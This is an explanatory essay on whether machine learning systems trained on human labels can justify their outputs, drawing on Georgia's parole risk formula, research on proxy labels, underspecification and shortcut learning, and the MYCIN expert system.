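# Can machine learning systems trained on human-provided labels justify their outputs?

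## How a system learns from labels, and what justifying an output means

Supervised learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns from examples that already have answers, called labels, attached. A developer might collect a hundred thousand online comments, each labeled "toxic" or "not toxic", and let the program adjust itself until its labels match those in the collection. The program then labels new comments. Developers build spam filters, credit-scoring systems, programs that read medical images and many of the risk-scoring systems used in criminal justice this way. A label-trained system has learned to reproduce labels supplied from outside.

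Engineers can measure how often a label-trained system agrees with its labels, but the people affected by its outputs tend to want a justification. A loan officer who turns down an applicant can usually say why, and the applicant expects the answer to report what led to the refusal and show that it was right. The system reaches a refusal using numbers fitted to past cases, and it is much less clear that anything in those numbers could show that the refusal was right.

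### Features, labels and weights

A feature is one item of information about a case: a person's age, a count of arrests, whether a comment contains a certain word. In the simplest systems every feature has a weight. The computer multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, usually together with a constant:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the features, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The sum z can be any number, positive or negative. When the label is a yes or a no, a standard further step converts z into a number p between 0 and 1, which one can read as the estimated probability of a yes:

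p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Statisticians call this combination logistic regression. A sum of 0 gives a probability of one half, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives about 0.12.

Training finds the weights. The computer starts from arbitrary ones, often zeros, works out p for an example and compares it with the label y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The usual measure of error is −ln(p) when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0, so a confident wrong answer costs far more than a hesitant one. The computer then nudges every weight in the direction that shrinks the error:

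new wⱼ = old wⱼ + η(y − p)xⱼ

Here η is a small step size. If the label is 1 and p is 0.4, the weights on the features present in that example rise slightly, whereas they would fall if the label were 0. Thousands of examples move the weights in different directions, and training stops when no further small adjustment lowers the total error.

At that point the pulls cancel out. In plain logistic regression, this means that among the training examples with a given yes-or-no feature, such as gang membership, the average computed probability exactly equals the share labeled 1. The weight on gang membership is whatever number makes the two equal, given the other weights. The calculation uses only features and labels, so it doesn't include the reason for a label or whether a feature ought to affect the answer.

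Large neural networks learn through the same cycle of output, error and adjustment. They have millions or billions of weights arranged in layers, and no weight corresponds to just one feature.

Turning a score into a decision requires a further choice. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) use the example of a lender whose system estimates, from the records of past borrowers, the probability that an applicant will fail to repay. The lender rejects everyone above a cut-off, which it has to choose itself by weighing bad loans against lost customers.

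Some labels are human judgements, as when a moderator decides that a comment is toxic or a radiologist marks a shadow on a scan as a tumour. The person presumably had a reason, but the training data often hold only the label. Other labels are recorded outcomes, such as a missed payment or an arrest. Nobody had to assess the borrower or the suspect to create the label, and the record often serves as a proxy label, which stands in for something harder to observe, as an arrest does for a crime. Chatbots learn partly from a third kind of label. People write model answers to sample requests, or read two answers and pick the one they prefer, and training shifts the system towards what they wrote or picked. These labels can include written reasons, so a system can learn to produce reasons the same way it learns to produce anything else.

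### Georgia's parole formula

The State Board of Pardons and Paroles in the US state of Georgia, which decides when eligible prisoners may leave prison before their sentences end, uses one of the few consequential systems small enough to print in full. Georgia Statutes' *Parole guidelines system* requires the Board to maintain guidelines consistent with its "primary goal of protecting society". The guidelines combine the severity of the crime with a risk score. On its page *Parole Consideration, Eligibility & Guidelines*, the Board says the score is meant to predict a felony arrest within three years of release. In label terms, past parolees whom police arrested for a felony in that period are 1s, and the rest are 0s. When the Board announced the present design in *Parole Board adopts updates to the Parole Decision Guidelines* (2017), it reported that a contractor, Applied Research Services,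 had worked from more than 26,000 Georgia parole cases.

The weights for men below come from the chart of the Georgia State Board of Pardons and Paroles (2023), which the Board lists as current. The right-hand columns apply them to two imaginary prisoners with the same record, a property offence with four felony and two misdemeanour arrests. One entered prison at 25 and the other at 60.

| Feature | Weight | Aged 25 | Aged 60 |
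|---|---|---|---|
| Main current offence is a property crime | 0.284 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Entered prison on a revoked parole or probation | 0.238 | 0 | 0 |
| Each felony arrest | 0.093 | 0.372 | 0.372 |
| Each misdemeanour arrest | 0.052 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Validated gang member | 0.548 | 0 | 0 |
| Each year of age at admission to prison | −0.049 | −1.225 | −2.940 |
| Any violent disciplinary charge in prison | 0.443 | 0 | 0 |
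| Sum | | −0.465 | −2.180 |

The arrest counts include the arrest that led to the current imprisonment. Women have a separate list, on which a property offence adds only 0.055 and a prior arrest for a felony drug offence adds 0.585. Anyone with the men's chart can compare the effects of different features. For example, one more felony arrest raises the sum by as much as being about two years younger. Most of the features are fixed on the day a man enters prison. The chart uses his age on admission however long he serves, and no feature records good conduct, which the Board reviews separately.

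A sum of −0.465 cannot be the final score. In its 2017 *Notice of Intent to Consider Amending an Agency Rule*, the Board announced a score that "will range from zero to one", and in the current rule, the Board's *Parole Consideration*, the boundaries between risk groups for men are 0.478294 and 0.659933. Neither document explains how the sum becomes the score or lists a constant. Logistic regression is the natural reading, because it is the standard way to convert an unbounded sum to a number between 0 and 1, and researchers have long applied it to this problem, among them Bradshaw (1987), in *Multivariate Actuarial Prediction of Felonious Recidivism of Male Parolees*. If that is correct and the constant is zero, the 25-year-old scores 0.386 and the 60-year-old 0.102. A different constant would change both scores, but the older man's estimated odds of arrest, p/(1 − p) for a score p, would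 still be 18 per cent of the younger man's.

The two boundaries divide the scale into three bands. Before 2017 the Board added up whole-number points, and its *Parole Decision Guidelines, Time to Serve GRID* had bands for low, medium and high risk. The decimal boundaries replaced the old point ranges in the rule. The band and the severity of the crime together determine a recommended time in prison, which the Board may reject. For burglary of an occupied dwelling, a property crime at the highest severity level, the recommendation is 65, 75 or 90 per cent of the sentence, depending on the band.

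With the constant set to zero, both imaginary men fall in the lowest band and are recommended to serve 65 per cent of their sentences, so their difference in age changes their scores but not the advice to the Board. If both men are also recorded as gang members, the younger man's score becomes 0.521 and the older man's 0.164. This moves the younger man into the middle band, and on a ten-year sentence his recommended time in prison is a year longer than the older man's.

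The Board also revised the weights in July 2023 but kept the 2017 boundaries, so a man with an unchanged record could get a different score. On the Board's earlier chart for men, gang membership added 0.308, and it now adds 0.548. Each year of age subtracted 0.060, and it now subtracts 0.049. The 25-year-old's sum under the earlier weights would have been −0.622.

### Explanation and justification

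The Board describes its guidelines as an aid to "explainable" decisions, and a prisoner has 30 days after a decision to contest his score in writing. Suppose the 25-year-old asks why his score is higher than that of a 60-year-old with an identical record. Georgia's chart gives a complete answer, because the 35-year age gap at 0.049 a year comes to 1.715, the whole difference between the two sums. Few human decision-makers could answer such a question as exactly. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another, and concluded that people nearly always want to know why one thing happened rather than another.

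If he then asks why his age should count against him, the arithmetic doesn't provide a reason. This isn't because the formula is opaque, since it is public apart from the missing constant and conversion, and its seven features are easy to add up.

Miller borrows a distinction from the computer scientists Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton that separates the prisoner's two requests. An explanation lets an observer understand what caused a decision, while a justification gives reasons why the decision is good and need not describe how it was made. Each can exist without the other. A full trace of a decision may reveal that it was terrible, and a lawyer may build a sound case for a decision that the judge made on a whim.

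The word "why" covers both, which is part of the trouble. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?". Planets are spherical because of physics and not for any purpose, whereas ball bearings are spherical because a designer wanted them to roll. The training procedure provides a good answer to "how come?" for the weight on age, since −0.049 is roughly where the pulls of all those past cases cancelled out. It provides no answer to "what for?", because no part of the procedure specifies a purpose for age. The Board did have purposes when it adopted the formula, so that question has to go to the Board.

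Miller also imagines a conversation in which a user asks a system that sorts pictures of small creatures why it called one a spider and not a beetle. The system replies that the creature has eight legs. Asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it answers that nearly all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labelled "Spider". For an entomologist with well-labelled pictures, this is reasonable evidence, and the picture does show a spider. But the explanation ends there, and its justification depends on whoever labelled the pictures. In the Georgia case, the equivalent answer would be that, among past parolees with otherwise similar records, police arrested the younger men more often. That supports a prediction, but it does not yet answer a man who accepts the prediction and objects to what the Board does with it.

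Tajouri and colleagues give the most detailed account of the distinction between explanation and justification for automated decisions. In their terms, an explanation informs someone of "what actually happened in the decision-making process", and it succeeds when that person understands. A justification is meant to establish that the decision is legitimate, using reasons that the person affected can find reasonable. In their lending example, the lender explains a refusal by saying that the applicant's income is below the threshold for safe repayment. The applicant may well ask who set the threshold and why they set it there. The lender starts to justify the refusal by saying that the threshold protects borrowers from debts they cannot carry, that it follows regulatory guidelines, and that applicants close to it can have their cases reviewed.

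Tajouri and colleagues base their framework on the work of two thinkers. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished action aimed at getting one's way from communicative action, in which people try to reach agreement and are ready to back their claims with arguments. The legal theorist Chaïm Perelman treated argument as an effort to win the reasoned assent of a particular audience, and held that no argument in itself binds everyone. Tajouri and colleagues use these ideas to build four models, each of which can be used to explain or to justify.

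A technical account appeals to scientific soundness, which for Georgia would be the 26,000 cases and the statistics done on them. A norm-oriented account appeals to a law or moral standard, such as the statute that requires guidelines. A norm explains the system only if it actually shaped the design, but it can justify any system that complies with it, even if the designers never considered it. An expressive account explains by reporting the values the designers built in, and justifies by appealing to values the recipient shares. The communicative model is an exchange of arguments in which the recipient can reply. Tajouri and colleagues consider it the strongest when the interests of the two sides diverge, as a prisoner's and a parole board's generally do.

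They apply the framework to Parcoursup, the French platform for university admissions. Parcoursup matches applicants to places using a published algorithm and is not itself trained on labels, but it draws similar complaints. The ministry offers technical help and can point out that the platform complies with the law. Rejected applicants with excellent marks object because they believe that good students deserve the course they choose, and neither legal compliance nor an explanation of the matching procedure addresses that belief.

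Tying justification so closely to the recipient's agreement is a problem because people accept bad reasons and reject good ones, and an institution that wants acceptance can pick whichever reasons please. Tajouri and colleagues recognise this, and give the example of a company whose software rejects every job applicant from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company tells the applicants that it hires locally to support the community, which may satisfy them while hiding the exclusion of poorer or minority candidates. Tajouri and colleagues' test is whether people could endorse the reasons through reasoned deliberation, which is more demanding than whether they happen to agree. Even so, the example shows that we need ways to ask whether a reason is good and whether it was the real one before asking whether anybody finds it persuasive. A justification is therefore best taken as an account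 of why an output or decision is right or acceptable by some standard, with the standard open to challenge.

### Motivating and normative reasons

Moral philosophers have a term for each of these two checks. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), starts from the idea that a reason for something is a consideration that counts in favour of it. This is a normative reason, and it exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. Jonathan Dancy, in *Practical Reality* (2000), distinguishes it from a motivating reason, the consideration in light of which an agent acted. Dancy thinks of these as two roles rather than two sorts of object. The same consideration can play both, and does so whenever somebody acts for a good reason.

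A parole board member votes against release because the prisoner's file records a recent assault on a guard. The assault is the member's motivating reason. If it counts against release, it is also a normative reason. If a clerk mixed up two files and this prisoner assaulted no one, the member still acted on what was in the file, but the prisoner's real record contained no such normative reason to deny release. If the member was also tired and would have voted the other way in the morning, tiredness helps explain the vote, but it is neither kind of reason because the member never weighed it for or against release.

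Age is a cause of the formula's score, since changing the age changes the sum. An explanation reports causes of this kind, and tiredness was another. Saying that the formula treated youth as a reason for a high score goes further, because it assumes that a column of seven weights can take something to be a reason. Nothing in how the formula works requires that assumption. It is harder to say whether much larger systems take things to be reasons.

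The people around the formula certainly had motivating reasons, and they put their reasons for one change on record. In 2017 the Board stopped counting a prisoner's past convictions and began counting arrests, because research had shown arrests to be "a better statistical predictor of future criminal behavior". That is clearly a good reason for someone who wants to forecast arrests. But a critic who accepts all the Board's data could still object to it as a reason for keeping a man in prison longer, because an arrest is not a finding of guilt and the formula adds 0.093 for each felony arrest whether or not a court went on to convict.

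The same gap exists for age. Police arrest younger parolees more often, which is a reason to believe that a 25-year-old is more likely to be arrested than a 60-year-old. It is a reason to hold the 25-year-old longer only with a further premise, roughly that time in prison should rise with the danger a person poses. The statute's goal of protecting society gives that premise some support. Someone who thinks prison time should depend on blame will reject it, and may add that young people are usually less to blame, so youth should shorten the time. The weight on age would be −0.049 whichever view was right, so it can't settle the disagreement.

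### Four questions to keep apart

People who ask whether a system trained on labels can justify its outputs may mean any of four questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

To check whether the output is right for the spider, one can look at the animal. A risk score of 0.386 can't be checked against one man's outcome, because it is compatible with his being arrested and with his not being arrested. It can be checked against a group, since about 39 per cent of all the men who score about 0.386 should have a felony arrest within three years if the scores are accurate. The National Institute of Corrections, a US federal agency that advises prisons and parole boards, points out that such instruments support conclusions about groups, while parole authorities have to make predictions about individuals.

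*Is it right to use the system?* This question is more about the institution than the individual case. A parole board might defend its formula by arguing that the law requires guidelines, that prisoners with the same record get the same score, or that the alternative is guesswork. If the defence succeeds, it justifies using the formula even when an output is wrong, since every useful predictor makes some errors. Giving the right output is not enough to justify using a system, since a coin toss will often do that and no board should use one.

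*Can the system cite a good reason?* A good reason here is a normative one, a consideration that really counts in favour of this output in this case. Georgia's formula provides no reasons. A clerk reading from the chart can cite the man's age, but then has to defend the premise that makes age relevant. A chatbot asked about the same file could write a fluent paragraph that cites the man's youth and states the premise linking youth to reoffending.

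*Did that reason produce the output?* Every line of the chatbot's paragraph might be sound even if something else in the file, perhaps the prisoner's home address, had determined the result. The paragraph would then give a good reason that played no part in the output. The Georgia case is the reverse. Anyone can confirm by hand that the 35-year age gap made the difference of 1.715, but nobody has told the man of 25 why it should.

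## What labels record and what they leave out

A system trained on labels can pass on the labellers' reasons only if it receives them in some form, and it usually receives very little of them. Suppose a moderator reads a comment that repeats a racial slur in order to condemn it. She notices the quotation marks, remembers that the site lets people report abuse they have received, hesitates, and decides that the comment is not toxic. The dataset records only the comment and a 0, for "not toxic". A colleague who skimmed the comment and missed the slur would have entered the same label, and the data would not show the difference.

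Developers often ask several people about each item and combine the answers. If 12 of 20 moderators call a comment toxic, a majority vote stores a 1, exactly as it would if all 20 had agreed. Training on all 20 answers keeps the split but loses the source of it. For an output p, the average error on that comment is

−0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p is 0.6, so the system does best by predicting the share of people who said yes. That share could come from 20 people who all found the comment borderline. It could also come from two camps with firm and opposite views about whether mocking a religion is hateful. Anyone defending the decision would need to say quite different things in the two situations.

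### Asking about facts and asking about rules

A label also depends on the question the labeller answered. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters. According to Zewe's MIT News article *Study*, their experiment grew out of an earlier project on how a system might justify its predictions. While collecting data for that project, the researchers noticed that people sometimes answered differently when asked what an item contained than when asked whether it broke a rule.

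Researchers gathered four collections of 2,000 items each and invented a rule for each collection. An item broke the rule if it had at least one of three features.

| Collection | Features that break the rule | Extra violations when labellers judged only the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (dress code) | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
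| Meals (school policy) | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs (apartment building) | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments (online forum) | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

The labellers were online workers in the United States and Canada. One group never saw the rule and answered yes or no for each of the three features. The researchers counted any yes as a violation. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified the answer. Twenty people from each group judged every item.

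The rules depend only on the features, so the two procedures should give the same result. In all four collections, though, the group that judged only facts produced more violations, by the margins in the table. Some of this difference could arise because a person who answers three questions has three chances to say yes. But on 11 of the 12 features, people who knew the rule were also less likely to report the feature. For example, they were less likely to call a meal sugary when they knew that sugar would get it banned.

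The two groups differed most where the facts were debatable. They gave significantly different verdicts on 38 per cent of all the meals, but on 63 per cent of those where at least a fifth of the facts-only labellers disagreed with the rest. For comments the overall figure was 3.5 per cent. Balagopalan and colleagues also checked whether the people who judged violations answered differently because they knew more about the setting. They told a third group the purpose of the exercise, for instance that the meals should be "healthy and wholesome", but not the rule. This group's answers still differed significantly from those of the people who judged violations.

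Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone, though Balagopalan told Zewe that the team did not test why the difference arises. If they are right, labellers chose some labels partly because they believed close calls should favour the accused, but the labels do not record that reason.

The difference between the labels also affected the models trained on them. For each collection, the researchers trained some models on the facts-only labels and others on the rule judgements, then tested them all against rule judgements of new items. The models trained on facts-only labels were less accurate and predicted violations where people had found none. On average, they lost as much accuracy as models do when 20 to 40 per cent of the labels are corrupted or 50 to 95 per cent of the data is removed. In the comments collection, switching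 to rule judgements improved a small language model by 5.5 per cent, while moving to a much larger model without changing the labels gained 2.1 per cent.

The researchers chose items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, so the gap may be a different size in an ordinary stream of comments. They also treated the more lenient group's answers as the standard. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should decide the facts first or reach a verdict first. But a developer who inherits a file of 1s and 0s often cannot find out which question the labelers were asked.

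The labels in this experiment did include reasons, in the form of ticked features, and the models learned to predict those too. Such a model can output "violation" together with "high sugar content", which looks like a verdict and the reason for it. In training, however, the verdict and the three features were four separate answers to match. The total error was the sum of the four errors, with no added penalty for predicting a violation but none of the three features.

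### Proxy labels

Nobody keeps a complete record of crimes, so developers of risk scores use arrests or convictions, as Georgia's contractor did. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined how closely arrests match crimes. They used police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents with one victim and one offender, in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016, to calculate how often the police made an arrest.

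Arrest rates varied widely by place and offence. Within a state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and forcible rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault. Fogliato and colleagues trace most of that difference to lower arrest rates in areas where more of the offenders are Black. They suggest that police may put fewer resources into crimes with Black victims, and that residents may be less willing to cooperate with police they distrust. Earlier research they cite found that minorities faced a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. A score trained on arrests can therefore be too high for a group on one offence and too low on another, so no single correction would work for all offences.

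Adding more information can make this worse. Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one district and a tenth in another, and where people live has little effect on whether they offend. Four arrests then suggest about eight offences in the first district and about forty in the second. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) point out in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that in such a case, of two people with the same arrest record, the one in the heavily policed district has probably committed fewer crimes and will probably commit fewer in future, but is more likely to be arrested again. A system that predicts arrests and uses the district as a feature will give that person the higher score.

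They also derived a general condition. Call the features already in use X, the extra feature Z, the true outcome Y (offending) and the proxy Y′ (arrest). Let S be the best prediction of the proxy from X and Z together. Measured against the true outcome, the average squared error changes as follows when a developer adds Z:

error with Z − error without Z = G − 2C

G, the improvement in predicting the proxy, is never negative. C is the average covariance between S and Y among people with the same X, which is positive if those with higher scores offend more. When C is zero or negative, any feature that improves the prediction of arrests makes the prediction of crime worse. A developer can calculate G from the data but needs the true outcome to calculate C.

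Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county, using real data on later arrests but simulated data on offending. Adding the location of the arrest made predictions of offending worse under some assumptions about policing and crime, and better under others. Choosing between those assumptions requires knowledge of how the police work, which the arrest labels don't contain.

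In medicine, researchers can sometimes observe both the proxy and the thing it stands for. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. They compared 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. The program used insurance records, excluding race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile.

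The program's scores corresponded to almost the same costs for Black and white patients. Among the 5 per cent with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for white patients. This happened because Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible causes such as transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. They then simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

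To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new predictors on the same patients, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
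| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each predictor does best on its own label and reasonably well on the others, but the Black share of the group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Choosing cost made some sense because the care programme was partly meant to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that one could defend any of the three labels as a measure of who would benefit. Still, to justify passing over a sick patient, a hospital would have to argue that expected cost is the right basis for giving people care, since the program's accuracy would not justify the decision.

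The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* calls this mismatch between an algorithm's ideal target and its actual target "label choice bias". *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a measure, AEquity, for detecting it early. Its developers applied the measure to 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available data, to choose between labels based on cost and labels based on chronic illness. The measure helps only if someone has already recorded a better label, and nobody has recorded one for crime.

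### Many rules fit the same labels

Even perfect labels would not show which rule produced them, because any finite set of answers fits more than one rule. The philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) with a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. This person's answers all fit addition, but they also fit an invented operation Kripke called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5, and no earlier answer shows which rule the person had been using. Kripke's sceptic also denies that anything else about the person settles the question, including private thoughts and habits, but the argument about labels depends only on the point about past answers.

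Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible cases, and a rule assigns a yes or no to each. If a developer has correct labels for 1,000 of these cases, each of the other 24 could be yes or no, so 2²⁴ rules, nearly 17 million, match every label.

Most of those rules are as odd as quus, and nobody would propose them. The troublesome ones are sensible rules that happen to give the same labels to the collected cases. Here are two such rules, applied to four labelled comments and two new ones.

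| Comment | Label | Toxic if it attacks someone | Toxic if it contains a swear word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a damned fool" | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
| "Go to hell, you clown" | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
| "Thanks, this fixed my printer" | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| "I think the tax figures are out of date" | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| "People like you belong in a cage" | None | Toxic | Not toxic |
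| "Damn, what a goal" | None | Not toxic | Toxic |

Both rules score four out of four. A developer would normally test them on further comments kept aside from the same collection, but if attacks and swearing go together throughout the collection, both rules will pass that test too. The first rule detects attacks, which are a reason to remove a comment, while the second detects swearing, which usually accompanies them. A moderator who removed "You are a damned fool" could defend the decision by citing the attack. The system gives the same output, but its perfect score doesn't show whether the attack affected that output.

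D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that this happens in practice. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases from the same source. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the daily rate of transmission β and the average number of days D a person is infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the case counts determine only that difference. Setting β to 0.3 and D to 10 fits the early counts as well as setting β to 0.7 and D to 2, because both give growth of 0.2 a day. But by the standard formula for the epidemic's peak, the first version has about 30 per cent of the population infected at once and the second less than 5 per cent.

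D'Amour and colleagues trained the same neural networks many times, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting weights. Fifty copies of one image classifier all scored within a fraction of a percentage point of 75.9 per cent on ordinary test pictures, but their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on heavily pixelated versions of those pictures. Ten copies of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease also differed more on images from a type of camera not used in their training.

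Another of their experiments bears more directly on the question of reasons. They made 100 versions of a language model that rates how similar two sentences are, and all agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these results and the real proportion of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions and only 0.3 in others. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed these large differences in how much the versions relied on gender.

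### Shortcuts

A system that matches its labels by relying on something irrelevant has learned a shortcut. Researchers often call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans was responding to slight changes in the questioner's expression and could not answer without seeing the questioner's face.

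Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found a medical example in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays from before the COVID-19 pandemic with 535 from a newer collection that included COVID patients. An existing model, PubMedCLIP, which had learned from many medical images without diagnostic labels, turned each X-ray into a list of numbers. They then trained a classifier on those numbers to tell COVID from non-COVID cases. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6 per cent.

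The classifier's accuracy differed greatly between the two sources behind that figure. It was right about every X-ray from the older collection, but none of those could show COVID, so recognising the source would have been enough. In the newer collection, it wrongly reported COVID in 40 per cent of the patients who did not have it. Kauffmann and colleagues used a method that traces which parts of two images make a model treat them as similar. For the pairs of COVID patients they show, the similarity came from written annotations on the scans.

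This evidence depends on the reliability of the tracing method, but in another test the researchers altered the pictures directly. CLIP, a general image model, appeared to recognise garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the photographs. When the researchers added the logo to every picture in a set of eight kinds of truck, the model's accuracy fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. The model therefore made some use of the logo, though most of its answers stayed the same.

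Some shortcuts are the best available way to match the labels. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles. The marks reflect the doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that isn't in the photograph, so a system that ignored them would score worse on the training data. In the toxic-comment example, by contrast, the better rule is no less accurate, but training on the labels does not favour it.

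### How far more varied data helps

Developers can narrow down the possible rules by collecting more varied examples. Adding "Damn, what a goal" with the label "not toxic" eliminates the swearing rule, and in the count above, each new labelled case halves the number of rules that fit. Training methods also favour some rules over others, which is one reason people don't worry about a system learning quus. But this preference can work against the developer. Training may favour the swearing rule because a swear word is easier to detect than an attack.

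D'Amour and colleagues' results give some idea of how much variety in the training data helps. Besides the fifty image classifiers, they tested thirty copies of a larger model that had first trained on a much bigger collection of pictures. On photographs of household objects in unusual settings, average accuracy was 26 per cent for the smaller model and 52 per cent for the larger one. Two copies of the smaller model disagreed on 51 per cent of those photographs, and two copies of the larger one on 25 per cent. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of a bigger model. The larger copies disagreed on only 9 per cent of ordinary test pictures of the same kinds of object, so their agreement there was still a poor guide to what they would do elsewhere. These models date from 2020, and current ones may well do better.

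Someone also has to decide which kinds of varied examples to collect. A person who adds "Damn, what a goal" already suspects that the system may rely on swearing and knows that swearing shouldn't determine the label. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for whatever behaviour an application requires, so the people who design the tests have to supply the reasons missing from the labels.

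For proxy labels, more data of the same kind doesn't help, because it makes the system better at predicting the proxy. The manufacturer of the health program repeated Obermeyer and colleagues' analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with one that combined cost and health, keeping the same features and training method. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

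Labels on real cases also cannot distinguish between two rules that agree on every real case. In a standard philosophical example, every animal with a heart also has kidneys. A system that sorts animals by their hearts and one that sorts them by their kidneys would agree with each other, and with the labels, on every real animal. To find out which organ a system relies on, someone would have to test it on an invented animal that has only one of them, or look inside the system.

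## Applying a criterion and understanding the reason for it

A rule can be correct and written in plain English without containing the reason for it, so knowing which rule a system follows does not settle whether the system can justify its outputs. The classic example is MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. Doctors and programmers wrote its hundreds of rules by hand instead of training it on labels, so the rules were known.

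A doctor using MYCIN typed answers to its questions and could type WHY in response to any of them. William Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces a session in which the program asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. The first WHY displayed a rule linking this to whether the patient's immune system was suppressed. The second displayed a rule linking immune suppression to steroid use, and the third a rule linking steroid use to the bacteria that might be causing his meningitis. That last rule gave *E. coli* a strength of 0.4 and *Klebsiella* 0.2.

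Each WHY moved the explanation one step along the chain of rules. But MYCIN could not tell a doctor why steroids point to *E. coli*, because the program did not include the fact that steroids weaken the immune response and let bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. The 0.4 was also hard to interpret. Clancey found that such numbers generally mixed the probability of a cause with a judgement about how important it was to consider that cause when choosing a treatment. The order of the questions could also mislead, since MYCIN often asked one question before another only because someone had entered its rule first.

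### The tetracycline rule

Another MYCIN rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule included only the age and the drug, not this reason. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why this rule was hard to understand. He knew what every word meant but couldn't see why the rule was right, which made him wonder in what sense MYCIN understood it. At the time he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but he later thought the label should have described them as the team's representations of what three doctors knew.

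A doctor who knows that tetracycline is withheld from young children because it stains their teeth can tell when to break the rule. If a six-year-old has an infection that may kill her and tetracycline is the best hope, the doctor can accept the staining. MYCIN's rule would still exclude the drug, because it contains nothing about teeth to weigh against the child's life.

Knowing the reason for a rule also helps in cases that no rule covers. Clancey describes a San Francisco Bay Area outbreak of a fungal meningitis that people normally caught by visiting the San Joaquin Valley. The patients had not travelled there, but freak winds had carried the organisms to them. A rule based on travel would have counted against the right diagnosis. A doctor who knew why travel mattered could work out that the organisms had reached the patients some other way.

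Programmers could add "unless the infection is life-threatening" to the tetracycline rule, but somebody who knew the reason for the rule would have to think of the exception. A label-trained system might learn it without anyone writing it down. If the system were trained on thousands of past prescriptions, including enough for gravely ill children, and the data recorded how ill each child was, it could learn that doctors sometimes gave those children tetracycline. That would make it more flexible than MYCIN, but it would still be learning exceptions that doctors had already made, and it could not apply the reason for the rule to a new drug that also turned out to stain teeth.

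Clancey wrote a program that printed reasons for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. The program restated each rule as a step in the usual course of an infection. For the rule linking alcoholism to one type of bacterium, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and leaves the patient more open to infection. A machine can therefore display a justification if somebody supplies one.

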